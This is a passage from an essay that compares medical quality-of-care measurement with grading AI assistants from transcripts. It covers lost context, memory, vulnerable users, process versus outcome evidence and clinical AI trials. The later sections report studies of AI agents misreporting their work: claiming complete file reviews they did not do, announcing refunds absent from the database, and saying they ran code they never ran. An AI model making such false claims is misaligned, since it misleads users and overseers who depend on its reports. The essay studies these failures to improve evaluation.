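The actors could have been wrong too. For *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice* (2002), actors hid audio recorders on themselves, and the researchers compared 40 recorded visits with the checklists that the actors filled in afterwards. The two agreed on 91% of 1,258 items. Taking the recording as the truth, the actors' sensitivity was 95% and their specificity 85%. About two-thirds of the disagreements were items that an actor credited and the recording didn't contain, probably because the researchers had told the actors to give doctors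 the benefit of the doubt. The line that best fitted the data was

actor's score = 0.4 + 1.03 × recording's score,

so an actor's 68% corresponds to about 66% on the recording. If the earlier actors were equally generous, generosity explains only two or three of the 14 points.

Doctors reported spotting the actor in 27 of the 40 visits, and may have been more careful as a result. That makes the visits less typical but has little effect on the comparison, since both accounts describe the same visit. The researchers could not check another 287 items from the physical examination, because an audio recording doesn't show, for example, whether a doctor looked at a patient's fingertips.

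Real patients are harder to use as a check. In *Concordance of care processes between medical records and patient self-administered questionnaires*, Khanji, Schnitzer and colleagues (2019) compared the records of 759 patients in Quebec with the patients' own answers. Doctors and nurses met 51% of the quality standards according to the patients and 37% according to the records. Half the patients with high blood pressure said someone had told them how to measure it at home, but the records showed this for only 15%. Only 18% of patients said someone had discussed how illness affected their lives, but the records showed this for 34%. Patients forget conversations and clinicians forget to write them down, so without a recording nobody can tell which source was more accurate.

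### Notes that fit the wrong diagnosis

Better note-taking would not have caught most of the errors in another study that used actors. Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues wrote the cases for *Uncharted territory*, so they knew the right treatment for each. In one case, a patient's asthma was getting worse, in some versions because the patient could not afford the inhaler. Across 399 visits to 111 doctors, errors in care were predicted to cost about $174,000. A reviewer with only the medical records could have identified errors accounting for $8,745 of that, or 5%.

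The records looked sound because the treatment usually suited the diagnosis in the notes, but the doctor had got that diagnosis wrong. A doctor who never asks about money may prescribe a stronger drug and write a consistent note about worsening asthma. A word-for-word record of the visit would show that the doctor didn't ask, but it still wouldn't include the patient's finances.

### What an AI transcript keeps and what it loses

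An AI transcript is more like the hidden recording than the chart. A complete log has every word of the conversation, so Rosenfeld's presumptive faults mostly disappear. If the log has no question about blood, the assistant didn't ask about blood. But even a complete log can leave out facts about the user and the situation.

| Missing from the transcript | Could the assistant have known it? | How it could change the verdict |
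|---|---|---|
| System instructions, which the company running the product gives the model | Yes | A reply that names no possible causes looks evasive, but the company had forbidden diagnosis |
| Stored memory and earlier sessions | Yes, if the product supplied them | The assistant doesn't ask about smoking because the user answered that last month |
| State of files and accounts | Often, by checking | An agent deletes a folder that was a spare copy, or the only one |
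| Age and expertise | Often, by asking | A bare drug dose suits a pharmacist but not a teenager |
| State of mind | In part | Reassurance settles one person and feeds another's compulsive checking |
| Facts the user misreported | Seldom | The woman with the cough takes a second medicine and forgot to mention it |

Developers can save system instructions, stored memory and a copy of the files an agent worked on along with the messages. But no log will include a medicine that the user forgot to mention, and clinicians argue that nobody can read a person's state of mind from text alone.

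Donabedian noted that a doctor often knows a good deal about a patient from previous visits, so a question the doctor seems to have skipped may have been unnecessary. Observers assessing doctors dealt with this by choosing new patients. An evaluator of AI assistants could avoid the same problem by grading only first conversations, but would then learn nothing about how the assistant treats people it has talked with before.

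### Dropping the earlier messages

Evaluators can even lose part of the conversation itself if, for convenience, they store and replay only the user's last message. If the woman with the cough had ended by asking "Should I stop taking it, then?", an evaluator who saw only that message would not know what "it" was.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, measured how much this matters in 180 conversations, half from a private commercial collection and half from PRISM, a public dataset of research participants' conversations with chatbots. Tannenbaum compared a model's answer when given the whole conversation with the same model's answer when given only the last message. A judge model decided whether the two differed materially, meaning that the difference could change what the user does, for example because one answer made a different recommendation or broke a constraint. Differences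 in wording, tone or detail didn't count.

After weighting to match the full collections, the answers differed materially in 44.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 33.8% to 56.1%). The rate was 68.5% in the commercial conversations and 35.4% in PRISM. Without the earlier messages, the average score for how well the answer satisfied the request fell from 3.80 to 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Part of the 44.7% may be due to chance. Two answers to the same full conversation can also differ, but Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition and so didn't measure how often they do. In a third condition, the model received a summary of the earlier messages, of at most 160 words. Satisfaction was almost back to normal at 3.78, yet 30.8% of answers still differed materially from the full-conversation answer, so many of these answers may be equally good alternatives. Chance doesn't explain the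 drop in satisfaction as easily, because it should make the answer without context better about as often as worse, but the full-conversation answer scored higher in 36.2% of cases and lower in 6.0%.

The experiment withheld context from the model but not from the grader. But if the earlier messages change which answer is right, a grader who hasn't seen them will judge the answer by the wrong standard. The size of the effect in other settings is unknown. Tannenbaum excluded high-stakes medical, legal and financial requests, and did not test memory that carries over between conversations.

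### Giving the judge the user's memory

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people prefer answers from a model that has stored memory about them. Eighty-seven people supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT and a profile drawn from their past conversations and recent events. A model answered each question twice, once with nine entries from the person's profile and once without. When the model had ordinary instructions to use memory where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and found the two about the same in the rest. When the instructions told it to personalise wherever it could, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

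In this study, giving the memory to the judge model did not work well as a fix for missing context. On the 291 pairs where people had a strong preference, the judge chose the answer with memory 67.2% of the time, while people chose it 45.0% of the time. The judge apparently favored answers simply for using personal facts. It matched the person's choice in about 58% of pairs, slightly more than the 55% it would have matched by always choosing the answer without memory.

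The researchers selected these pairs because memory made a large difference to the answer, so the figures don't describe everyday use. When ten of the participants repeated the task three days later, they favoured the same answer in only 68% of comparisons. People may also prefer an answer without benefiting from it. Still, the result suggests that a judge with more information won't necessarily judge as the user would.

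Memory can also make a reply worse in ways that a grader would misread. *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) gives examples in which one retrieved memory makes a reply more helpful and another makes it inappropriate. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models bring facts from one part of a user's life into conversations where they don't belong, and whether stored facts make models more likely to agree with the user. If the log omits the memory, a grader can see the agreement but can't trace it to a stored note about the user's opinions.

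### One reply, two users

Suppose someone asks how to lose weight without joining a gym or paying for a diet plan. The assistant recommends keeping a steady calorie deficit by eating a bit less and moving a bit more, and suggests weighing in once or twice a week.

Advice to restrict food and monitor weight is good if the user is a healthy 45-year-old man whose doctor has told him to lose some weight. It is cheap and moderate, and he can start today. But if the user is a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia and is still in therapy, the same advice encourages behavior much like the illness she is recovering from. Both users could have sent the same messages, so a reader cannot tell from the transcript whether the advice was safe.

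The girl is a fictional user from *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A judge model then scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, with and without the profile. Replies averaged about 5 ("safe") without the profile. When the profile was included, the same replies still scored 5 or 6 for the least vulnerable users but only 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable. For users of medium vulnerability, only the health advice scored a point lower.

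Users might close the gap by saying more about themselves. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts from the profile to the question and collecting new replies. With five facts, scores for the most vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4. That was still about a point below the score from a judge who hadn't seen the profile.

The study's exact effect sizes are doubtful because nobody checked the judge model's scores against human experts' scores, and because the judge's instructions allowed it to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users than the other scoring rules implied. That allowance could account for half of the original two-point drop and all of the gap that remained after the users disclosed five facts. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because the case of the girl with anorexia doesn't depend on the scale.

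### Judging the assistant by what it could know

Evaluators need to record separately whether the assistant acted reasonably and whether its help suited the person who received it. An assistant that gives sound general advice to a girl is not to blame if nobody told it she has anorexia, just as a doctor who reasons well from bad data is not. But the advice is still just as dangerous to her, and if evaluators count such cases as good help, their figures will overstate how safe users are.

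What the assistant could have known also includes what it could have found out by asking. The transcript shows whether it asked about the user's health or advised anyone with a history of eating disorders to speak to a doctor first. If it did neither, a grader can see the omission and mark the response down.

How much asking to expect is a question of costs. Let p be the share of people sending this message who are at risk, a the chance that a question leads an at-risk user to an answer that avoids the harm, H the size of that harm, and c the nuisance of one more question. Asking is worthwhile if

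p × a × H > c.

If p is 2% and a is one half, both invented values, the question is worth asking when the harm is more than 100 times as bad as the nuisance. A relapse into anorexia easily passes that threshold. Hardly any question is worth asking before renaming a file, and an assistant that asked everyone for their medical history would drive users away. A single transcript doesn't show p or a, so someone has to estimate them from other evidence before a rubric can fairly require the question.

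Even blame can depend on facts that the messages leave out. If the assistant's stored memory held a note about the girl's anorexia from an earlier conversation, its reply was a serious failure. If she had entered her age when she signed up but the app never passed it to the model, the fault would lie at least partly with the company's design. If neither the memory nor the app held anything about her, the assistant has a much better excuse. The transcript could contain the same question and reply in all three cases.

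## Whether a good conversation predicts a good result

Medical researchers sometimes prefer process evidence even when they could collect outcomes, because they need far fewer patients to detect a difference in treatment than to detect the difference in deaths that it causes. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, calculated how many fewer patients are needed for heart attacks.

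### Counting treatments instead of deaths

They began with four treatments that trials had shown to save lives after a heart attack: aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors. From the trial results, they estimated that if 30% of patients would die without any of these treatments, giving them to every suitable patient would reduce that to about 14%.

They then imagined two hospitals, A and B, that each admit 450 heart attack patients a year from identical populations. Hospital A uses none of the treatments, and 30% of its patients die, compared with 25% at Hospital B. Full use of the treatments would lower mortality by 16 percentage points, so B's 5-point advantage corresponds to 5/16 of full use, or about 31%.

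To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in deaths, an evaluator needs about 1,350 patients from each hospital, or three years of admissions. Detecting the difference in treatment takes only 27 from each, mostly because that difference is larger. The hospitals are 31 points apart on treatment but 5 points apart on deaths, and the number of patients needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference. If the gaps were smaller, with 29% of B's patients dying, the evaluator would need 73 years of death records but only four months of treatment records.

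These assumptions make the death count look more informative than it would be in practice. Mant and Hicks assumed that their hospitals had identical patients, which real hospitals never have, and a very high death rate. In some of the trials behind the treatments, only 11% of untreated patients died. At that rate, full treatment would save about 5 patients in 100 rather than 16, and the death count would be an even weaker measure of the care.

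The calculation works only because of the trials. Records of 27 patients can show that hospital B gives more aspirin, but we know that aspirin saves lives from large earlier experiments. Mant and Hicks consider it inappropriate to monitor a process without evidence that it improves outcomes. They also acknowledge leaving out aspects of care such as the skill of the cardiac arrest team. The more those aspects matter, the more useful it is to count deaths. In *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care*, Mant (2001) argues that one advantage of outcomes is that they can reflect skills that are otherwise hard to measure. But he thinks outcome measures are worth improving only where differences in care are likely to change outcomes noticeably and the outcome is common enough to reveal a difference.

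Transcript grading has the same statistical advantage. A few dozen conversations are enough to show that one assistant asks about medicines much more often than another. But there is usually no equivalent of the aspirin trials to show that asking leads to better results.

### Small differences between real hospitals

Later, *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (Bradley et al., 2006) compared 962 American hospitals on heart attack treatment measures such as giving aspirin and beta blockers, advising patients to stop smoking, and restoring blood flow quickly. Better scores on some measures went with lower mortality, but all the scores together explained only 6.0% of the variation between hospitals in deaths within 30 days, after adjustment for differences in patients. Predictions of a hospital's death rate based on all the scores would typically have errors only about 3% smaller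 than those from guessing the average for every hospital.

*Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008) describes a larger study, in which Werner and Bradlow used 2004 data from 3,657 hospitals to compare those at the 75th percentile of the treatment scores with those at the 25th. For heart attacks, mortality differed by 0.6 percentage points at 30 days and 1.2 points at one year. For heart failure, the differences were 0.1 points or less.

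Gaps of this size can occur even when the treatments work. Mant and Hicks estimated that for patients with an 11% risk of death, full treatment saves about 5 more lives per 100 patients than no treatment. Two hospitals whose use of the treatments differs by 10 percentage points should therefore differ in mortality by only about half a percentage point. Real hospitals that all give aspirin to most patients are much more alike than the imaginary hospitals A and B.

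For most of the heart attack measures, the mortality gaps were about three times as large as trials of those treatments would predict. Hospitals that reliably give aspirin probably also do other things that save lives. If so, the score partly reflects good care that nobody measured. This makes it more useful for choosing a hospital but a less reliable target for improvement, because a hospital can raise its aspirin score without changing anything else. According to *Paying for Performance in Population Health*, measuring performance on an indicator generally improves that indicator but may not improve patients' overall health.

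The same thing could happen with a rubric. Suppose users do better with assistants that score well on it, because capable models both satisfy the rubric and give sound advice. Training a weaker model to satisfy the rubric would raise its score, but its advice might not improve.

### Why individual patients can show a stronger link

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Quality of care is associated with survival in vulnerable older patients* (Higashi et al., 2005) studied high-risk people aged 65 or over who lived at home and belonged to two managed care organisations. The quality measures ranged from blood sugar checks for people with diabetes to pneumonia vaccination. Within three years, 18% of the patients who had received more of the recommended care had died, compared with 28% of those who had received less.

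Several differences from the hospital studies could explain this study's stronger result. It scored many kinds of care instead of a few treatments for one illness, and it followed people for years, which gives preventive care time to work. It also compared individual patients, some of whom had received far more of the recommended care than others. A hospital's score averages over all its patients, which hides most of that variation.

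A study of American cancer care shows how much this last difference can matter. *Hospital‐level compliance with the commission on cancer's quality of care measures* (Nussbaum, Rushing and colleagues, 2021) tested eight measures on 768,969 cases from 1,323 hospitals. On six of the eight, patients whose care met the measure survived longer than those whose care didn't. But when the researchers compared hospitals, higher compliance was associated with better survival on only two measures. Women under 70 who received radiotherapy after breast-conserving surgery died at about half the rate of those who didn't, yet hospitals that gave it more consistently had no better survival.

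An invented example shows how a treatment can halve deaths everywhere while the hospital that uses it more has the higher death rate.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who receive the treatment | 90% | 60% |
| Deaths among treated patients | 12% | 9% |
| Deaths among untreated patients | 24% | 18% |
| Deaths among all patients | 13.2% | 12.6% |

Hospital A treats more of its patients, but its patients are sicker or its care is worse in other ways, which outweighs the benefit. *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* (Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar explanation for the conflicting studies. A trial changes one thing and holds everything else constant, whereas hospitals differ in many ways at once. Finding a link between hospitals, or failing to find one, therefore doesn't settle whether there is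 an effect on patients.

Comparisons between patients can mislead too. One lung cancer measure counted care as correct if surgery was not the first treatment for a certain stage of the disease. Patients whose care met the measure died at a rate 75% higher than patients whose care did not. Doctors probably operated on the fitter patients, and care also counted as correct if a patient received no treatment, as 16.4% of eligible patients did. Higashi and colleagues didn't assign care at random either, so some of their patients may have lived longer for reasons that also made it easier to give them the recommended care.

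These results are compatible. A treatment can help the people who receive it and still explain little of the difference in outcomes between hospitals. Comparing two assistants by their average rubric scores is like comparing two hospitals, so a weak link between those averages and users' results wouldn't show that the rubric's items are useless. Finding out whether an item helps requires an experiment that changes that item and little else.

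### Models that do well alone and users who don't

In medicine, doctors and nurses usually carry out the treatments that evaluators count. An AI assistant mostly gives advice, which the user has to understand and act on. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much is lost in those steps.

The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do on a five-step scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right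 course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. These participants did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

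The conversations show where the knowledge went missing.

| Stage | A relevant condition appears |
|---|---|
| The model answers alone, with the full scenario | 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the model |
| The model talks with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

Part of the first drop came from participants leaving out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only some of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

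The second drop happened after participants received the advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants picked correct suggestions only slightly more often than if they had chosen at random.

A transcript grader could have caught most of the first drop, including the dangerous advice about the dark room. But participants gave their final answers on a separate form. From the transcripts alone, a grader would have seen that the models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but not that about half of that benefit was missing from users' answers.

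Neither of the usual substitutes for testing with people, exam questions and simulated patients, predicted these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants, and the scenarios it found easy were not the ones that people found easy. Benchmarks like Amazon's, in which a model plays the patient, may therefore not predict how well people will do.

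The researchers collected the trial's data between August and October 2024. Current models are much stronger and may be better at drawing out missing symptoms, which could shrink the first drop. It is less clear that they would shrink the second, which happened after a model had already given the right answer. Participants were also acting out a scenario, and a person with a real headache might read the reply more carefully or panic. Finally, the trial measured people's decisions, which are only a step towards a health outcome.

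### Better notes in Kenya and Nigeria

Trained clinicians should find it easier than the public to use a model's advice. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a tool called AI Consult with its clinicians. It runs in the background while a clinician types up a visit, and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds. The clinician has to read a red alert before continuing but can ignore the advice.

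*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits. The tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the research team came mainly from Penda and OpenAI. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

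The researchers also had judge models rate visits, and those ratings showed a larger improvement than the physicians' ratings did. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. An evaluator who relied on the judge model would have been even more optimistic about a tool that had no clear effect on how patients felt.

The same network also took part in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Reviewers of 2,000 visits rated the notes from the AI group higher. The odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and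 the odds for an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. In absolute terms, the tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. But about 20 in 1,000 control patients had a treatment failure, so preventing even 5 would reduce failures by about a quarter. The trial gives no firm evidence of benefit, but it doesn't show that the better-rated notes had no value.

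Most patients at a primary care clinic get better within two weeks regardless of what the clinician writes in the notes, which makes a benefit hard to detect. The researchers say a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays. Some benefits would also appear only after the 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer in Nairobi who says the tool helped her notice an infant's heart murmur that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, and the child may need surgery. Catching a defect like this could matter a great deal to the family without changing the two-week failure rate.

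Still, the trial found little change even in treatment decisions, which link the notes to patients' health. The two groups did not differ clearly in correct antibiotic use for fever, in prescribing malaria drugs, or in starting treatment for high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but if the better notes reflected much better care, prescribing should have improved somewhat.

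The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. It prompts clinicians to fill gaps in what they write, and the reviewers judged that same text. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Kano, Nigeria, that can distinguish better notes from better care. Community health workers examined patients and drafted a care plan, then revised it after reading feedback from a language model. An on-site physician independently examined and treated the same patients, then rated the draft and revised plans without being told which was which.

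The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the feedback, and in 95% of cases said that it had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the error rate for the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more anaemia and urinary infection tests that came back negative, and they didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

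The researchers also asked academic doctors to judge the plans for 59 patients they had not met, using written records. These reviewers found errors in a smaller share of the revised plans than of the originals, a difference of 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw an improvement of only 4 points, which again could be chance.

That comparison is only suggestive. The researchers chose the 59 cases partly because the physicians' ratings had changed a lot between plans, and the margins of error for the two groups overlap. Much of the disagreement concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academic doctors, who had more training, may have been right to value the extra treatment more highly. Nobody treated patients according to the health workers' plans, so the study can't show whose patients would have done better. But it gives good reason to doubt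 that higher-rated notes mean better care when the same kind of tool helped write them.

### The case against scoring agents only on results

Looking only at results can also mislead evaluators. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is already a problem with AI research agents. Many benchmarks check only the agent's final answer, which can be correct even if the agent skipped required steps, relied on an outdated fact it remembered, or claimed to have used a tool that it never ran.

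Their remedy is a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the steps, which a judge model answers from the complete log. One task asked for the total points scored by Formula 1 drivers over 28 in the race after the one in which Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. GPT-4.1 gave the right answer but lost marks for adding up the points itself when the rules required it to run code, and scored 84 out of 100 for compliance. GPT-4.1-mini followed the steps more faithfully, scoring 97, but misjudged which drivers counted and got the total wrong. o3-mini scored 25 because it never checked the race calendar, settled on the wrong race, and wrote as if it had run code when it had not. A benchmark that checked only the final answer would give GPT-4.1-mini, which nearly succeeded, the same mark as o3-mini, which made up much of its work.

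The study is small and its models date from 2025. Across 15 tasks from an existing benchmark, o3-mini answered 40% correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 33%, a difference of one task, despite compliance scores of 44 and 70 respectively. The study still shows clearly that accuracy and compliance scores measure different things.

The argument for checking steps resembles Mant and Hicks's argument for counting aspirin. If an agent's shortcut produces a wrong answer once in 200 tasks, a benchmark with 15 tasks will probably miss it, but the log may show the shortcut every time. As with aspirin, the argument depends on evidence that the step affects the result. Gritta and colleagues don't test whether the shortcut leads to more errors, and they acknowledge that people may question whether the agent needed code to add up a few numbers. This would be fairly easy to test on tasks with known answers, by running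 the agent many times with and without the step and counting the wrong answers.

An assistant that claims to have used a tool it did not use, as with the calendar check in the cough example, is at fault even when the result is good. A rubric can therefore penalise such claims without any evidence about outcomes.

### When a rubric item can stand for an outcome

A rubric item can stand in for an outcome if experiments have shown that doing what the item describes improves that outcome for similar people, and if someone has measured any remaining steps between the item and the benefit. The grader also has to detect the act itself, not just a well-written account of it. A correlation between scores and results isn't enough, because the item may only be a sign of other good qualities.

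For hospital treatments, few steps remain. When a nurse gives a patient aspirin, the item and the treatment are the same event. With an assistant, the user comes in between. Suppose a new version of an assistant gives a certain piece of good advice in a larger share of the conversations that call for it. Let d be that increase, u the share of users who act on the advice but would not have done so otherwise, and e the benefit to each of them. The average gain is

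d × u × e.

Suppose the assistant gives the advice 20 percentage points more often, a quarter of the users who receive it act on it because of the assistant, and acting on it lowers their risk of serious illness by 4 percentage points. With these invented values, the gain is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.002, or two cases avoided per 1,000 conversations. A transcript grader can measure how much more often the assistant gives the advice (d), and medical trials can sometimes supply the effect of acting on it (e). Nobody can calculate the gain without also knowing what share of users act on the advice because of the assistant (u).

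| What the rubric credits | Evidence that it helps | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital gives aspirin after a heart attack | Trials that measured survival | Nothing essential |
| An assistant tells someone with heart attack symptoms to call an ambulance | Trials of the treatments that hospitals give | How many more people call |
| An assistant names a relevant condition | The UK trial found no benefit to users' decisions | A version of the advice that users take up |
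| A clinician's notes contain an appropriate diagnosis | Ratings rose in Kenya, with no clear change in patients' results | An effect on patients |
| An agent runs code instead of adding up numbers itself | A plausible argument | Error rates with and without the step |

The aspirin item meets the condition, but on the evidence from the UK, Kenya and Nigeria, no item for AI assistants does yet. The ambulance item comes closest, because trials have established the benefit of prompt treatment and the main unknown is whether people follow the advice. Researchers could find out by comparing how often people with these symptoms call for help with and without the assistant. They wouldn't need to wait to see who survives, because calls are much more common than deaths and can be observed within hours rather than years.

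## Follow-through by the assistant and by the user

Suppose the assistant in the cough example had more tools and ended the conversation by telling the woman that it had sent her clinic a message about the tablet, that it would ask her on Friday how the cough was, and that she should see her doctor within a week. The transcript alone does not show whether the message exists, whether the assistant asks about the cough on Friday, or whether the woman sees her doctor.

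Follow-through covers all of this, but each part can fail without the others failing. She might see her doctor even though the message was never sent, or receive Friday's question and ignore it. An evaluator who gives follow-through a single score will mix up a false statement, a missed follow-up and a user's own decision.

| Question | What the transcript shows | What further record would settle it |
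|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant do what it said it had done? | The claim and any logged tool calls | The state of the file, account or booking afterwards |
| Did it do what it said it would do? | The promise, and any reminder it set or note it saved | The product's scheduler and memory, and later conversations |
| Did it return to an unresolved matter? | That the matter was open at the end | Later conversations about it, and the user's word on whether it is still open |
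| Did the user act on the advice? | The advice, and sometimes the user's intention | A trace of the act, such as a clinic's record, or else the user's own report |

### Abnormal results that nobody followed up

Medical researchers were already counting failures to follow up in the 1960s. Donabedian describes a study of outpatient care by Huntley and colleagues that used only two measures: the share of examinations that left out certain routine procedures, and the share of abnormal findings that nobody followed up. A reviewer counting neglected findings doesn't have to make the difficult judgement of whether the doctor should have looked for a problem, because the doctor has already found it.

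The count needs a deadline, and Huntley's team used four weeks. A repeat blood test on day 20 would count as follow-up under that rule, but not under the 14-day window that Ciocco and colleagues used. A short window misses slow follow-up, and a long one may include care for a new problem.

How a study defines follow-up matters just as much. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* cites one study in which 6.8% of abnormal result alerts lacked proper follow-up and another in which 62% of abnormal glucose screening results lacked it. Clinical settings explain part of that difference, but the studies also defined "follow-up" differently.

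*The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays* surveyed primary care clinicians in the US veterans' health system. Almost a third reported that in the previous two weeks they had seen at least one patient with a clinically important treatment delay caused by a missed result. Cancer was the most common delayed diagnosis. The figure is a share of clinicians, not of test results, and it leaves out any result that was still unnoticed when the clinicians answered.

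All these clinicians used the same electronic record system, so storing information well evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. Reorganising staff also had limited success. Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results*, studied a move to team-based care in the same health system and found that, for most of the cancer-related tests, potentially missed follow-ups fell only in the short term.

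UK general practices mostly rely on patients to get in touch for their test results and have few fail-safes, according to *‘I guess I’ll wait to hear’*. An assistant that only replies when somebody writes to it also relies on the user to follow up.

Evaluators of such an assistant could borrow Huntley's measure by collecting conversations that ended with something unresolved and counting how many the assistant or the user came back to within a fixed period, which each study would have to choose. But silence is hard to interpret, because a woman whose cough has stopped has no reason to write. Suppose 100 conversations end with an open matter. Thirty users return to the assistant, 50 settle the matter elsewhere, and 20 are still stuck. From the logs alone, 70 matters would appear to have been dropped. Evaluators would have to ask the users to learn that only 20 were still open.

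### Checking a claim of finished work

When an assistant says it has already done something, an evaluator can immediately check for what should be different if the claim is true. If the assistant says it paid a refund, there should be a matching transaction in the account. If it says the tests pass, there should be a passing test run on the final version of the code, because a run from before the last edit may not apply to what the user received.

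A full log is enough to check some claims. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. They then searched the tool results for text from each file and counted a file as read if they found even one line that appeared nowhere else in the collection.

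Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. A grader can check such a claim against the complete log, but not from the final message alone.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was partial missed 76.8%, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest. The tasks were designed to be demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates shouldn't be read as rates for everyday work.

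Other claims are about things outside the conversation and have to be checked there. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer service conversations from a benchmark that compares the final database with the correct one. In one example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that isn't in the database. This pattern, which Advani calls false success, occurred in 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks.

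Those percentages are shares of failures, and false successes made up about 6% of all the conversations. The method also counts any failed task in which the agent's closing message confidently reports a completed action. Some of those agents may have made the change they described when the customer needed a different one.

In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, only 3% of failures were false successes. This suggests that independent checking helps, but Advani had only 15 such cases and one domain of this kind, so something else about telecom tasks may explain the difference.

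Agents that control robots make the same mistake with physical objects. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled robots by writing code and used camera images and sensor readings to judge whether they had finished. A separate verifier checked the result, but the agents couldn't see its verdict.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for ordinary work, drawn from real conversations between developers and coding agents. In one, the user reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and said that this would ensure the tables existed. When the user restarted the server, the same errors came back, because the new code skipped every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did.

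| Setting | What the researchers checked against | How often the claims were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File reviews | Logged tool results | 52.8% of incomplete reviews claimed to be complete |
| Airline and retail service | Final state of the database | 45% and 48% of failed tasks |
| Robot tasks | A separate verifier | 15.0% to 34.2% of failed attempts, depending on the agent |
| Real coding sessions | The conversation and tool records | 37.2% of 435 work reports had at least one false or unsupported claim |

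The coding figure isn't comparable with the others because it is a share of all reports, including those on successful work, and even a long report counted if it contained one bad claim. After a user challenged such a claim, dealing with it took 4.3 further user messages on average.

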